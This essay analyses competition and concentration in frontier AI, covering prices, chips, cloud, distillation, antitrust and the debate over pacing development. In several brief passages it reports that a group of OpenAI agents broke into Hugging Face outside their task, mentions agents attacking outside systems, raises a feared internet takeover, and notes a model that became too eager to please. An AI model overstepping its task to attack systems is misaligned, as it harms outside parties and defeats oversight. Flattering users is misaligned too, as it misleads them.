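Much of the extra text comes from agents, models that carry out a long task in many steps. An agent typically rereads the record of its work at each step, and in these tests Fable 5.2 read about 100 tokens for every token it wrote. Customers can also choose how much effort a model puts in. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and cost $0.98 per task, while at maximum effort it scored 58 and cost $10.04.

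The cost of reaching a given level of performance still falls quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, and by mid-November the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score for about 15 percent of the cost per task. Customers satisfied with the performance of OpenAI's best September model could benefit from this drop, but those who always wanted the best model on the market paid more.

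Mowshowitz thinks that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it mainly for difficult, complex or long tasks. Many developers can supply models for everyday work, but only a few can supply them for the hardest work, so buyers who need those models have fewer alternatives if prices rise.

### Chips, cloud services and capital

The suppliers behind the models are more concentrated than the developers. In 2023, according to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train and run their models. The three largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power, had 74 percent of their market that year.

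Both shares are three years old and neither fits AI exactly. The cloud figure covers all kinds of cloud computing, and the GPU figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The five largest American technology firms also spent $400 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. This spending could have strengthened the leaders or brought in new suppliers, so the 2023 shares are a poor guide to the exact position today.

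The spending figures are a better guide to how hard it would be to enter the market. Few companies could raise $80 billion a year, the average for each of the five firms in 2025. A model developer can avoid most of this cost by renting computing power, which helps to explain how 47 companies entered the market. But it then depends on a few suppliers, some of which are competitors. Google and Amazon both sell cloud services and make their own models, Gemini and Ergo. French cable companies were in a similar position in the nineteenth century, when they had to buy cable from the British.

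The OECD worries that such firms could favour their own models, bundle them with other products or make it costly for customers to leave. It does not say that they already harm competition, and thinks the question needs further analysis.

### What the companies have but do not sell

The rankings above cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI says leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score.

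Unreleased models make the lag of open-weight models look shorter than it is. If a company's private model is three months ahead of the one it sells, an open-weight model three months behind the one it sells is six months behind the private model.

Companies also release some models only to chosen customers. Anthropic first offered its Mythos models to selected companies, citing cybersecurity. The OECD objects that this can give those companies an undue advantage and make it harder for them to switch suppliers later. The safety argument is also reasonable, because a model that can find security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Giving defenders early access both protects the public and favours the chosen companies, so the motive alone is not enough to judge whether the practice is harmful.

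On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they were also withholding research findings (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

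The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum cryptography standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Customers may therefore get a model that lacks, or refuses to use, an ability its maker has seen in testing.

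Withholding the details is probably safer while other organisations are still replacing the weak cryptography, but it also prevents outsiders from telling how far ahead the unreleased models are. The best clue in the statement is that two companies made such discoveries independently within months of each other, which would have been less likely if one company had been far ahead of the rest in private. The statement also includes a warning that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

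### Monopoly, oligopoly or contested market?

Nvidia is the clearest candidate for a monopoly under the more-than-half rule, since its share was far above half in 2023. If the top three cloud providers together had 74 percent of the market and none was far larger than the others, then none had more than half, and cloud computing was an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers.

The market for frontier models is also an oligopoly. Three companies supply most of the top-ranked models, though Meta and Moonshot are close enough to lead on some individual tests. The three would count as a monopoly only if they acted as a cartel. In November Anthropic and OpenAI set identical prices for their best models, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Matching prices can suggest an understanding like the one between Western Union and Postal Telegraph, but both companies had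 just cut their prices, which looks more like competition.

The market below the frontier is competitive because dozens of developers sell adequate models and open-weight ones are cheap. However, the OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, particularly if rapid gains in ability and preferential deals with chip and cloud suppliers give a few companies a lasting lead. Such a lead might first appear in unreleased models, which the rankings and price data don't cover.

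## Whether frontier AI shares the features that made past monopolies last

Companies in the historical cases kept control for decades only when a barrier stopped rivals from catching up, usually high fixed costs, network effects, scarce inputs or legal rights. AI developers have some version of each barrier, though few work as they did for the telegraph or the telephone.

### Fixed costs and the case for a natural monopoly

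A telegraph company had to string its wires before it could send a message, but each extra message then cost little. AI has similar economics. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide a developer's costs into initially training a model, adapting it to particular uses, and running it to answer customers. Initial training is by far the largest fixed cost. When they wrote, spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled every year for about fifteen years. One model can write software, edit text and plan a holiday, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

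Whether rising training costs lead to monopoly depends on how fast the market grows. If customers pay developers $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying competitive requires spending $10 billion a year on training, the market can support four developers. If training costs triple to $30 billion while that surplus doubles to $80 billion, it can support only two. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, but don't know whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

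They see a precedent in the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years and only one or a few survived. Rising costs also seem to have driven three small AI developers into deals with larger companies in 2024. In one deal, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million to license its technology.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman expect that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few models will survive for each kind of application. They doubt that open-source models will prevent this, because running such a model at scale still requires the same chips and cloud services.

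Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with the market. They cite a guess that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On those figures, the training run cost about one month's revenue. The $1 billion leaves out failed experiments and most salaries, but even several times that amount would not shut out a well-funded rival. Mobile phone networks offer some support for their view. Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, points out in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that several networks compete in the United States although each cost billions of dollars to build.

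### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that every advance soon becomes a commodity because of fast followers, developers that match a leading model some months later at much lower cost. They expect fast followers because the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Each improvement also takes a disproportionate amount of extra computing power, so a developer that spends far less than the leader ends up only slightly behind. They add that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, a second railway could have competed with the first within a few years.

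However, falling costs alone would not let a follower catch up cheaply within six months. If costs halve every eight months, a $10 billion training run still costs $5.9 billion to repeat after six months, and the cost takes about 27 months to fall to $1 billion. Falling costs also don't fully explain Goldstein and Salib's best example. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and cost more than $100 million to train. About 21 months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model, V3, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million, while the halving rate would predict about $16 million. A quick and cheap follower therefore probably needs some other saving, such as avoiding the leader's failed experiments or learning from the leader's model.

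### How much a leader must earn before the price falls

Suppose a leader spends $10 billion to train a model, a follower matches it six months later for $1 billion, and competition then pushes the price down to the cost of running the model. To recover its $10 billion in those six months, the leader's revenue must exceed its running costs by about $1.67 billion a month.

That assumption is slightly too harsh, because the follower also has to recover its $1 billion and would not enter if it expected to earn nothing. If the price stays just high enough for each company to earn $1 billion after the follower arrives, the leader needs only $9 billion from its period alone:

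| Follower arrives after | Monthly profit needed if the leader earns nothing afterwards | Monthly profit needed if it earns $1 billion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 6 months | $1.67 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 24 months | $0.42 billion | $0.38 billion |

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August, or about $5.4 billion a month. With a six-month lag, a company of that size would need to keep about 31 percent of its revenue as profit before training costs, which seems possible, but a two-month lag would raise that to 92 percent, which does not seem possible.

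A shorter lag is therefore better for customers only up to a point. If rivals could copy every model within two months, few companies would pay for the most expensive training, because only one with an enormous number of customers could hope to recover the money. That could leave one leader and many imitators. A two-year lag would make it easier for several companies to invest, but each could charge high prices for much longer. Goldstein and Salib think the present arrangement may be close to ideal, because the leaders earn enough to keep investing and followers soon compete away the extra profit.

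Their argument is about the profit from a single model, but a leader can release a new model before followers match the old one. It can then stay six months ahead for years, and throughout that time customers who need the best model can get it only from the leader. How much this lead matters depends on what customers lose by waiting. Epoch AI compares the average gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Cloutier and colleagues think the newest open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's revenue comes from. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

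OpenAI's early lead shows how quickly a strong position can weaken. At the end of 2023, its own products accounted for 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft products built on its models accounted for another 30 percent. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, so its technical lead shrank faster than its commercial lead.

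### If the best models stay private

Followers catch up partly by copying, which includes studying published research, hiring a rival's staff and training on its model's answers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models what happens if a leader stops improving. Copying helps a follower a great deal while the gap is wide and less as it closes, so catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests:

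catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the follower's initial speed of progress from copying, divided by the speed of its own research. If the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, u is about 3.9, so copying supplies roughly four-fifths of the follower's progress at first. The twelve-month figure comes from a proposal by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, so the result is no more reliable than their judgment.

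The same numbers imply that if a leader could prevent all copying, a follower would close the six-month gap at about a fifth of its former speed, taking about 29 months. No company can prevent all copying, because people carry ideas between companies even when the model stays private. But a company that keeps its best model to itself removes one of the ways followers learn, so the short lags of recent years are a poor guide to how fast rivals would match a model they cannot use.

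A developer could also widen its lead by withholding its best models. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which better internal models help a developer build the next model faster. Suppose a company is six months ahead. If its better models widen the lead by 6 percent a month and followers' copying narrows it by 8 percent, the lead shrinks. If the company stops selling its best model and copying narrows the lead by only 2 percent a month, the lead grows by 4 percent a month and doubles to a year in about eighteen months.

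Korinek and Vipra add the condition that progress must not become harder too quickly. If each improvement takes much more work than the last, a company with better tools may keep its lead but not extend it. They also think a model that could improve itself without human help might give its owner a large monopoly. The historical cases have no close parallel to that kind of lead. Western Union's wires did not help it invent a better telegraph, although its profits helped it buy other people's inventions.

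### User data as a network effect

People joined the larger telephone network to reach the people already on it, and where rival companies refused to connect their networks, some customers paid for two telephones. AI models don't need to be connected to one another to be useful. A person who asks a model to check a contract gains nothing directly when a neighbour signs up for the same model.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that data can have a similar role. The developer of a popular model collects more questions and corrections from users and uses them to improve the model, which attracts more users. They warn that the first company in a market could gain an insurmountable lead this way. Lawrence also describes a data network effect, which differs from the network effect that helped the Bell System.

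Goldstein and Salib think this argument is out of date. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on ever more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in simulated environments, where a model attempts hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need good problems and good ways to check the answers, and neither comes from having many users. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too eager to please.

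The data argument also has a weakness. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the company that is behind if each extra piece of data helps less than the last. A company with a million corrections may then gain more from the next thousand than a company with a billion would.

User data could matter again for work that a computer cannot simulate or check. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's job by watching video and telling a person what to do. They doubt that this would count as user data, since the developer might pay the person. But an agent that does real work for paying customers, and sees whether it succeeds, could supply similar data at no extra cost. Simulated training also replaces data with computing power, which makes having many users less of an advantage and having many chips more of one.

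### Agents, accounts and memory

Customers may also stay with a company because leaving is inconvenient, even if they gain nothing from its other users. This matters more for agents than for chatbots. Trying a new chatbot only requires typing a question, but an agent that books travel or pays bills needs access to its owner's email, calendar and accounts, and becomes more useful as it stores information about the owner's habits. A person might pay for two chatbots but probably wouldn't want two agents managing one calendar.

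Suppose a rival's agent is worth $10 a month more to a customer than the one they already use. Moving accounts, permissions and preferences takes an afternoon, which the customer values at $60, so switching is worthwhile only if the rival's agent stays better for more than six months. If the first company will match it in three months, the customer does better to stay. A company with many customers can therefore keep them by matching rivals quickly.

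Bundling can also keep customers from leaving. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026. Google, Meta and Microsoft tie theirs to products people already use. Around Google's assistant, Colville lists 29 of the company's products, including Android, Gmail and Maps. He lists 18 for Microsoft.

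Colville fears that one or a few companies will stand between people and almost everything they buy or read online. A company that owns an AI agent could charge shops high commissions or favour its advertisers. Colville's article is an opinion piece based on a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and agents are too new for anyone to know how often customers will switch between them. Still, bundling does not necessarily help the developers with the best models, since Anthropic and OpenAI own no widely used phone system or email service. Google has both, as well as a leading model.

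Model developers could also control what other companies build. Lawrence notes that Bell used its local telephone lines to keep out other manufacturers' equipment, and thinks model developers could do something similar through app stores and restrictive licences. This would matter most to application makers whose products work with only one model, and much less to those that can send the same request to several good models.

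### Chips, cloud capacity and electricity

British cable companies benefited because few firms could turn gutta-percha into reliable cable. With chips, too, the hard part is skilled manufacturing rather than raw material. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. When they wrote, Samsung was the only other company that could make comparably small and powerful chips. Factories making the smallest chips also need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, at up to $200 million each.

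A supplier's monopoly does not give any AI developer a monopoly as long as the supplier sells to all of them, as Nvidia did with the leading developers in 2024. The greater danger is that one customer reserves the scarce output. Apple reportedly bought all of TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips around 2020, so other companies had to wait. An AI developer that did the same could delay its rivals by a generation of chips, which is a long time in a market where leads last a few months.

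Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have designed their own chips, which weakens Nvidia's hold on the market. Goldstein and Salib regard Google's chips as new competition for Nvidia rather than a sign of concentration. But a new design still needs a factory that can make it, so competition among designers does little to relieve a shortage at TSMC. Rivals to the British cable-makers eventually built their own factories, but it took decades. Chip manufacturing is at least as hard to copy, and governments in the United States, Europe and China are spending tens of billions of dollars on it.

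Cloud computing is more like the railway land that Western Union needed for its wires, because a few companies control it and customers find it hard to leave. Some businesses have said they would not switch providers for a 20 percent discount, and some providers charge customers to take their data out.

Western Union's contracts with railways kept other telegraph companies out. The best-known exclusive contract in AI, between Microsoft and OpenAI, did not shut out competitors in this way. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that Microsoft's investment had made it OpenAI's only cloud provider, which gave Microsoft power over OpenAI but left everyone else free to rent computers elsewhere. In October 2024, OpenAI came closer to Western Union's practice when it required its new investors, including Nvidia, to agree not to invest in its rivals. That could make it harder for a competitor to raise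 money, but Nvidia could still sell the competitor chips.

A cloud company that develops its own models has a reason to give rival developers worse terms, as Bell did to long-distance companies such as MCI that needed its local lines. But it loses rental income if those developers leave. A developer can threaten to move to one of the other two large providers, whereas MCI had no other way to reach most telephone customers. The threat would be weaker if all three providers had their own leading models and computing capacity was short everywhere.

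Electricity is harder for one company to control, because many utilities produce it and governments usually regulate them. But large technology companies already put data centres near cheap power, and a site with a strong grid connection is like a railway route because a rival cannot use the same one. A company that signs up the best sites early could slow its competitors, though they could build in another region or country. Telegraph companies did not have that choice, since a line serving New York and Philadelphia had to reach both cities.

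### Copying without a master patent

Bell could sue anyone who sold a telephone without its permission, but no AI developer has a comparable right. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google then had the money, computers and expertise to dominate the field, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Most developers were fairly open in publishing their research on how they built models until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

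AI developers have become more secretive. Secrecy can protect a model's parameters, training data and training details, as long as the company keeps its computers secure. It protects general knowledge less well, because new developers hire people from established ones. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and seventeen months later it had a model among the top three on a popular ranking.

A developer also cannot keep secret what its model produces for paying customers. In distillation, another developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and any reasoning shown. The weaker model can gain abilities that were expensive to create, even though its developer never sees the stronger model's parameters.

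In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies collected billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through intermediaries called "transfer stations" and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk among developers. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

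The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost, which Goldstein and Salib's best example relies on, is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. If they are right, following is cheap partly because leaders pay for some of the followers' research, and better protection against copying would make following slower and more expensive.

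The advisory says that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after V3 and R1 had come out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake does not refute the general accusation, but it makes it harder to tell how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The American agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, but they object to copying restricted models by evading the rules on access.

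Those rules are mostly terms of service, which customers accept when they open an account. An AI company can close a customer's account or sue for breach of contract, but it first has to identify the customer, which is difficult when the customer goes through an intermediary, and a foreign court may not help. The terms also do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as a developer who finds the model's answers on a public website. If a customer has already published a distilled model's parameters, closing its accounts does not remove them from circulation.

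The dispute over training on a competitor's model outputs resembles the 1918 case in which the Associated Press stopped a rival agency, INS, from copying its fresh news. In both, the original is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic and OpenAI charged for their best models in November 2026, 10 billion tokens would cost $400,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large training run. The 1918 ruling covered only fresh news and still let INS use AP stories as tips. A similar rule for AI might bar competitors from training on a model's answers for the first year after its release, but let them study what the model can do and try to match it by their own methods.

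Such a rule would be harder to enforce than the 1918 rule. The AP could compare a rival's dispatches with its own, but a distilled model writes new answers, so proof would usually have to come from account records. Both news agencies were also American and subject to the same courts. Later changes in American law have left little of the 1918 doctrine.

The agencies recommend mainly technical defences. They want companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive. These defences do not depend on Chinese courts, but a company that wrongly suspects an honest customer would give them worse answers without telling them.

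Broad legal protection for AI outputs could also cause trouble for the companies that want it. Their models were trained on newspapers, books and websites, and some publishers are suing, including The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles in training. A developer that claims a right to stop others from learning from its model's answers would find it awkward to argue that publishers have no such right over their articles.

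## How control of frontier AI could end

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply most of the best AI models. A new technology, a court or a government could end their hold on the market, as they did with the older monopolies. But an investment crash could leave the largest firms with even fewer competitors, and a company whose AI does its research might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

### What could do to AI what radio did to cables

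Short-wave radio beat the cable companies because it could send messages overseas without cables. Britain's beam stations cost less than a tenth as much as the second Pacific cable. An equivalent for AI would have to do a frontier model's work without the data centres, chips and unpublished methods that the leaders have spent billions on.

Much cheaper training is an obvious way that control of frontier AI could end, but the leaders could use it too. Suppose someone finds a way to train any model for a tenth of the present cost. A newcomer could then build today's best model for $1 billion instead of $10 billion, but a leader that still spent $10 billion would get a model that would have cost $100 billion the old way. Cable companies could not adapt to radio like this because their cables were useless for it, whereas the leaders' chips would probably run the new method. Cheaper training would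 threaten the leaders mainly if spending more improved models very little, or if most customers no longer needed anything better than the newcomer's model.

Open-weight models already replace closed ones for some everyday work, but Narechania and Sitaraman consider open-source development an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. The best open-weight models may also depend on the leading companies' closed models, since the US government accuses several open-weight developers of training on those models' answers. Radio did not depend on the cables, but open-weight models might improve more slowly if the leading companies stopped selling their best models.

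Cheap models would not necessarily end the leaders' control, which could shift to another part of the industry. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes signs that models are becoming commodities and predicts that developers will look for profit in applications, the products that customers use directly and find harder to leave. When competition made long-distance calls cheap, American telephone companies made a similar move by selling bundles of local service, video and broadband.

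The closest parallel to radio would be a different kind of AI that ran well on ordinary computers, because the leaders' stocks of advanced chips would then lose much of their value. Nobody knows whether such AI is possible.

Today's leaders might also own whatever replaces their technology, much as the cable companies came under the same ownership as radio in 1929. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google after its researchers published the transformer, so making a breakthrough does not guarantee a lead. Today's leaders are also less likely than Western Union to ignore a threat. Western Union's managers preferred dividends to buying AT&T, whereas AI companies spend heavily on research. They could copy a promising method, buy the company that found it, or use their best models to look for it themselves.

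### Antitrust cases and the pace of AI

American antitrust suits ended the control of the Bell System and the Associated Press, but both took years:

| Measure | Months |
|---|---|
| Bell suit, from filing to settlement | 86 |
| Bell suit, from filing to break-up | 109 |
| Associated Press suit, from complaint to final ruling | 34 |
| Lag of open-weight models on general tests | about 3 to 6 |
| Time for the length of task AI can complete to double | about 3.6 |
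| Average time in first place on the Intelligence Index, July to November 2026 | about 1 |

The doubling time comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task, usually in software, by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For public models, that length is now up to 27 hours. If the trend lasted as long as the Associated Press case, the length would grow about 700-fold, to roughly 19,000 hours, or more than nine years of one person's work. The trend may well end sooner, but a court would still be ruling on evidence about products that had long since changed.

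*Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argues that antitrust enforcement after the fact is too slow to keep up with technology markets. This matters less for a lead of a few months, which competitors will end long before a court could. The advantages that last long enough to need a lawsuit, such as Nvidia's share of the chip market or an exclusive contract with a cloud company, also change more slowly, which gives courts more time to act. Antitrust is weakest when a company uses a short lead to gain a lasting advantage, for example by reserving most of the supply of advanced chips.

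Merger review is faster than a lawsuit. Companies planning a large merger in the United States have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days at first, before completing it. But an AI company can sometimes gain the benefits of a merger without one, as Microsoft did when it hired most of Inflection AI's staff and licensed its technology.

Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules made in advance to work better than lawsuits. Brookings proposes an independent agency that would first make companies offer computing power, models and distribution on fair terms, even to competitors, and then deal with harms such as unsafe products. The proposal draws on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which did not stop much of the old AT&T from recombining, even though the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions under it. Regulators can also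 side with the incumbent, as they did when they approved nearly all of the telephone mergers they reviewed between 1921 and 1934.

The best-known federal inquiry into AI companies concerns consumer protection rather than competition. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces both antitrust and consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls it the first major American regulatory action since the reports of AI agents attacking outside systems. The inquiry might change how companies test and sell their models, but it is not aimed at their market shares. It could even help the leading companies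 if smaller developers found new safety requirements harder to afford.

One private lawsuit does rely on antitrust law, but it challenges alleged cooperation between the leaders rather than their dominance. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies agreed to slow down AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money.

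### The case for slowing down together

The lawsuit concerns *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. The essay says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its next generation. Amodei also cites a July attack in which a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although this had nothing to do with their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He did not think a slowdown made sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

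A company that slows down alone may lose customers. Suppose two developers can each spend three months testing a new model. If only one tests, the other takes $2 billion of its sales. A developer that skips the tests expects to lose $0.5 billion from accidents. Each developer is therefore $1.5 billion better off skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If both skip them, each is $0.5 billion worse off than if both had tested, and the accidents also harm other people.

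An agreement to test would solve this problem if each company could check that the other was keeping to it. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei proposes that companies make checking possible by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.

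The legal difficulty is that a price cartel also depends on its members not cheating one another, so courts are suspicious when competitors say their agreement protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' rule against competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids led to unsafe work.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

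Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk publicly supported his proposals on the day he published them. But Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety, so the request was mainly Anthropic's. The plaintiffs treat these public replies as part of an illegal agreement. They will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that they said slowing down would be good.

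*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Gomez competes with these companies, so he has an interest too, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

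The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether safety agreements need an antitrust exemption. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but wanted government guidance. For example, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. AT&T did something like this when it made customers rent a "protective device" before connecting other companies' equipment.

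Supporters of cooperation answer that legal uncertainty can also do harm. Felstead (2025) says in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from joint testing and sharing information even when these are clearly beneficial. Another Lawfare article suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Senators Banks and Schiff backed a narrow bill of this kind in July, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

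There is a strong case for letting companies share warnings, because telling rivals about a dangerous failure is not an agreement to sell less or charge more. A joint limit on the speed of progress does restrict competition, but Amodei's safety argument depends most on such a limit. Congress could avoid this conflict by setting the limit itself. Companies would then need no private agreement, and the public would have some say in the limit.

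### The White House accord

The companies got a voluntary accord instead of a law. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the government announced no way to enforce it.

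Trump said of the voluntary accord on AI standards, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Stationers' Company also policed its own trade, English printing, with the state's support. But the Stationers could destroy an outsider's press, while the accord gives its signatories no power over anyone else.

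The companies chose to accept the accord, as AT&T chose to make the Kingsbury Commitment, its 1913 promises to the government. But AT&T was facing antitrust pressure, and its promises, such as a limit on buying competitors, were about competition. The 2026 promises mainly concern safety inside each company, so they could make AI safer without reducing anyone's control of the market. The Kingsbury limits on purchases weakened within four years, even though the Justice Department backed that agreement.

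The signatories also left open the possibility of later making the steps law. In 1921, Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. An exemption for safety talks would be much narrower, but Congress would need to keep it from growing to cover mergers or prices.

### Amodei's legislation and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, including by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. OpenAI had published its own plan for federal rules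 in June, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) says that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics had said much the same in July about an open letter from AI company employees who wanted the government to support slower development. The AI Daily Brief summarises their view as incumbents "pulling up the ladder behind them, dressed as safety".

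History gives some support to this suspicion. Theodore Vail accepted regulation of the Bell System when it suited his plan for a single telephone company, and the later law required newcomers to show that the public needed them. Compliance can also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Rules that cost $50 million a year to follow would take less than 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it brings in $65 billion, but 10 percent if it brings in $500 million. Congress could avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to companies that build the most capable models.

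A waiting period could preserve a company's lead or nearly remove it, depending on whom the rule covers. Suppose a leader is 100 days ahead and has to wait 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. If a follower also has to wait 90 days when it reaches the same point, the leader stays 100 days ahead. If the law lets the follower skip the wait because the leader has already shown that models at this level are safe, the lead shrinks to 10 days. A foreign company outside the law would also gain 90 days on the leader.

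That is one reason many supporters of a slowdown want an international agreement. Amodei thinks countries could most easily agree to ban narrow, dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He expects agreement to be harder on testing models before release, harder still on a speed limit for AI that improves itself, and hardest on a general slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also recommends moving from American rules to international ones, the earlier the better. But Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the coordination a slowdown would need is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

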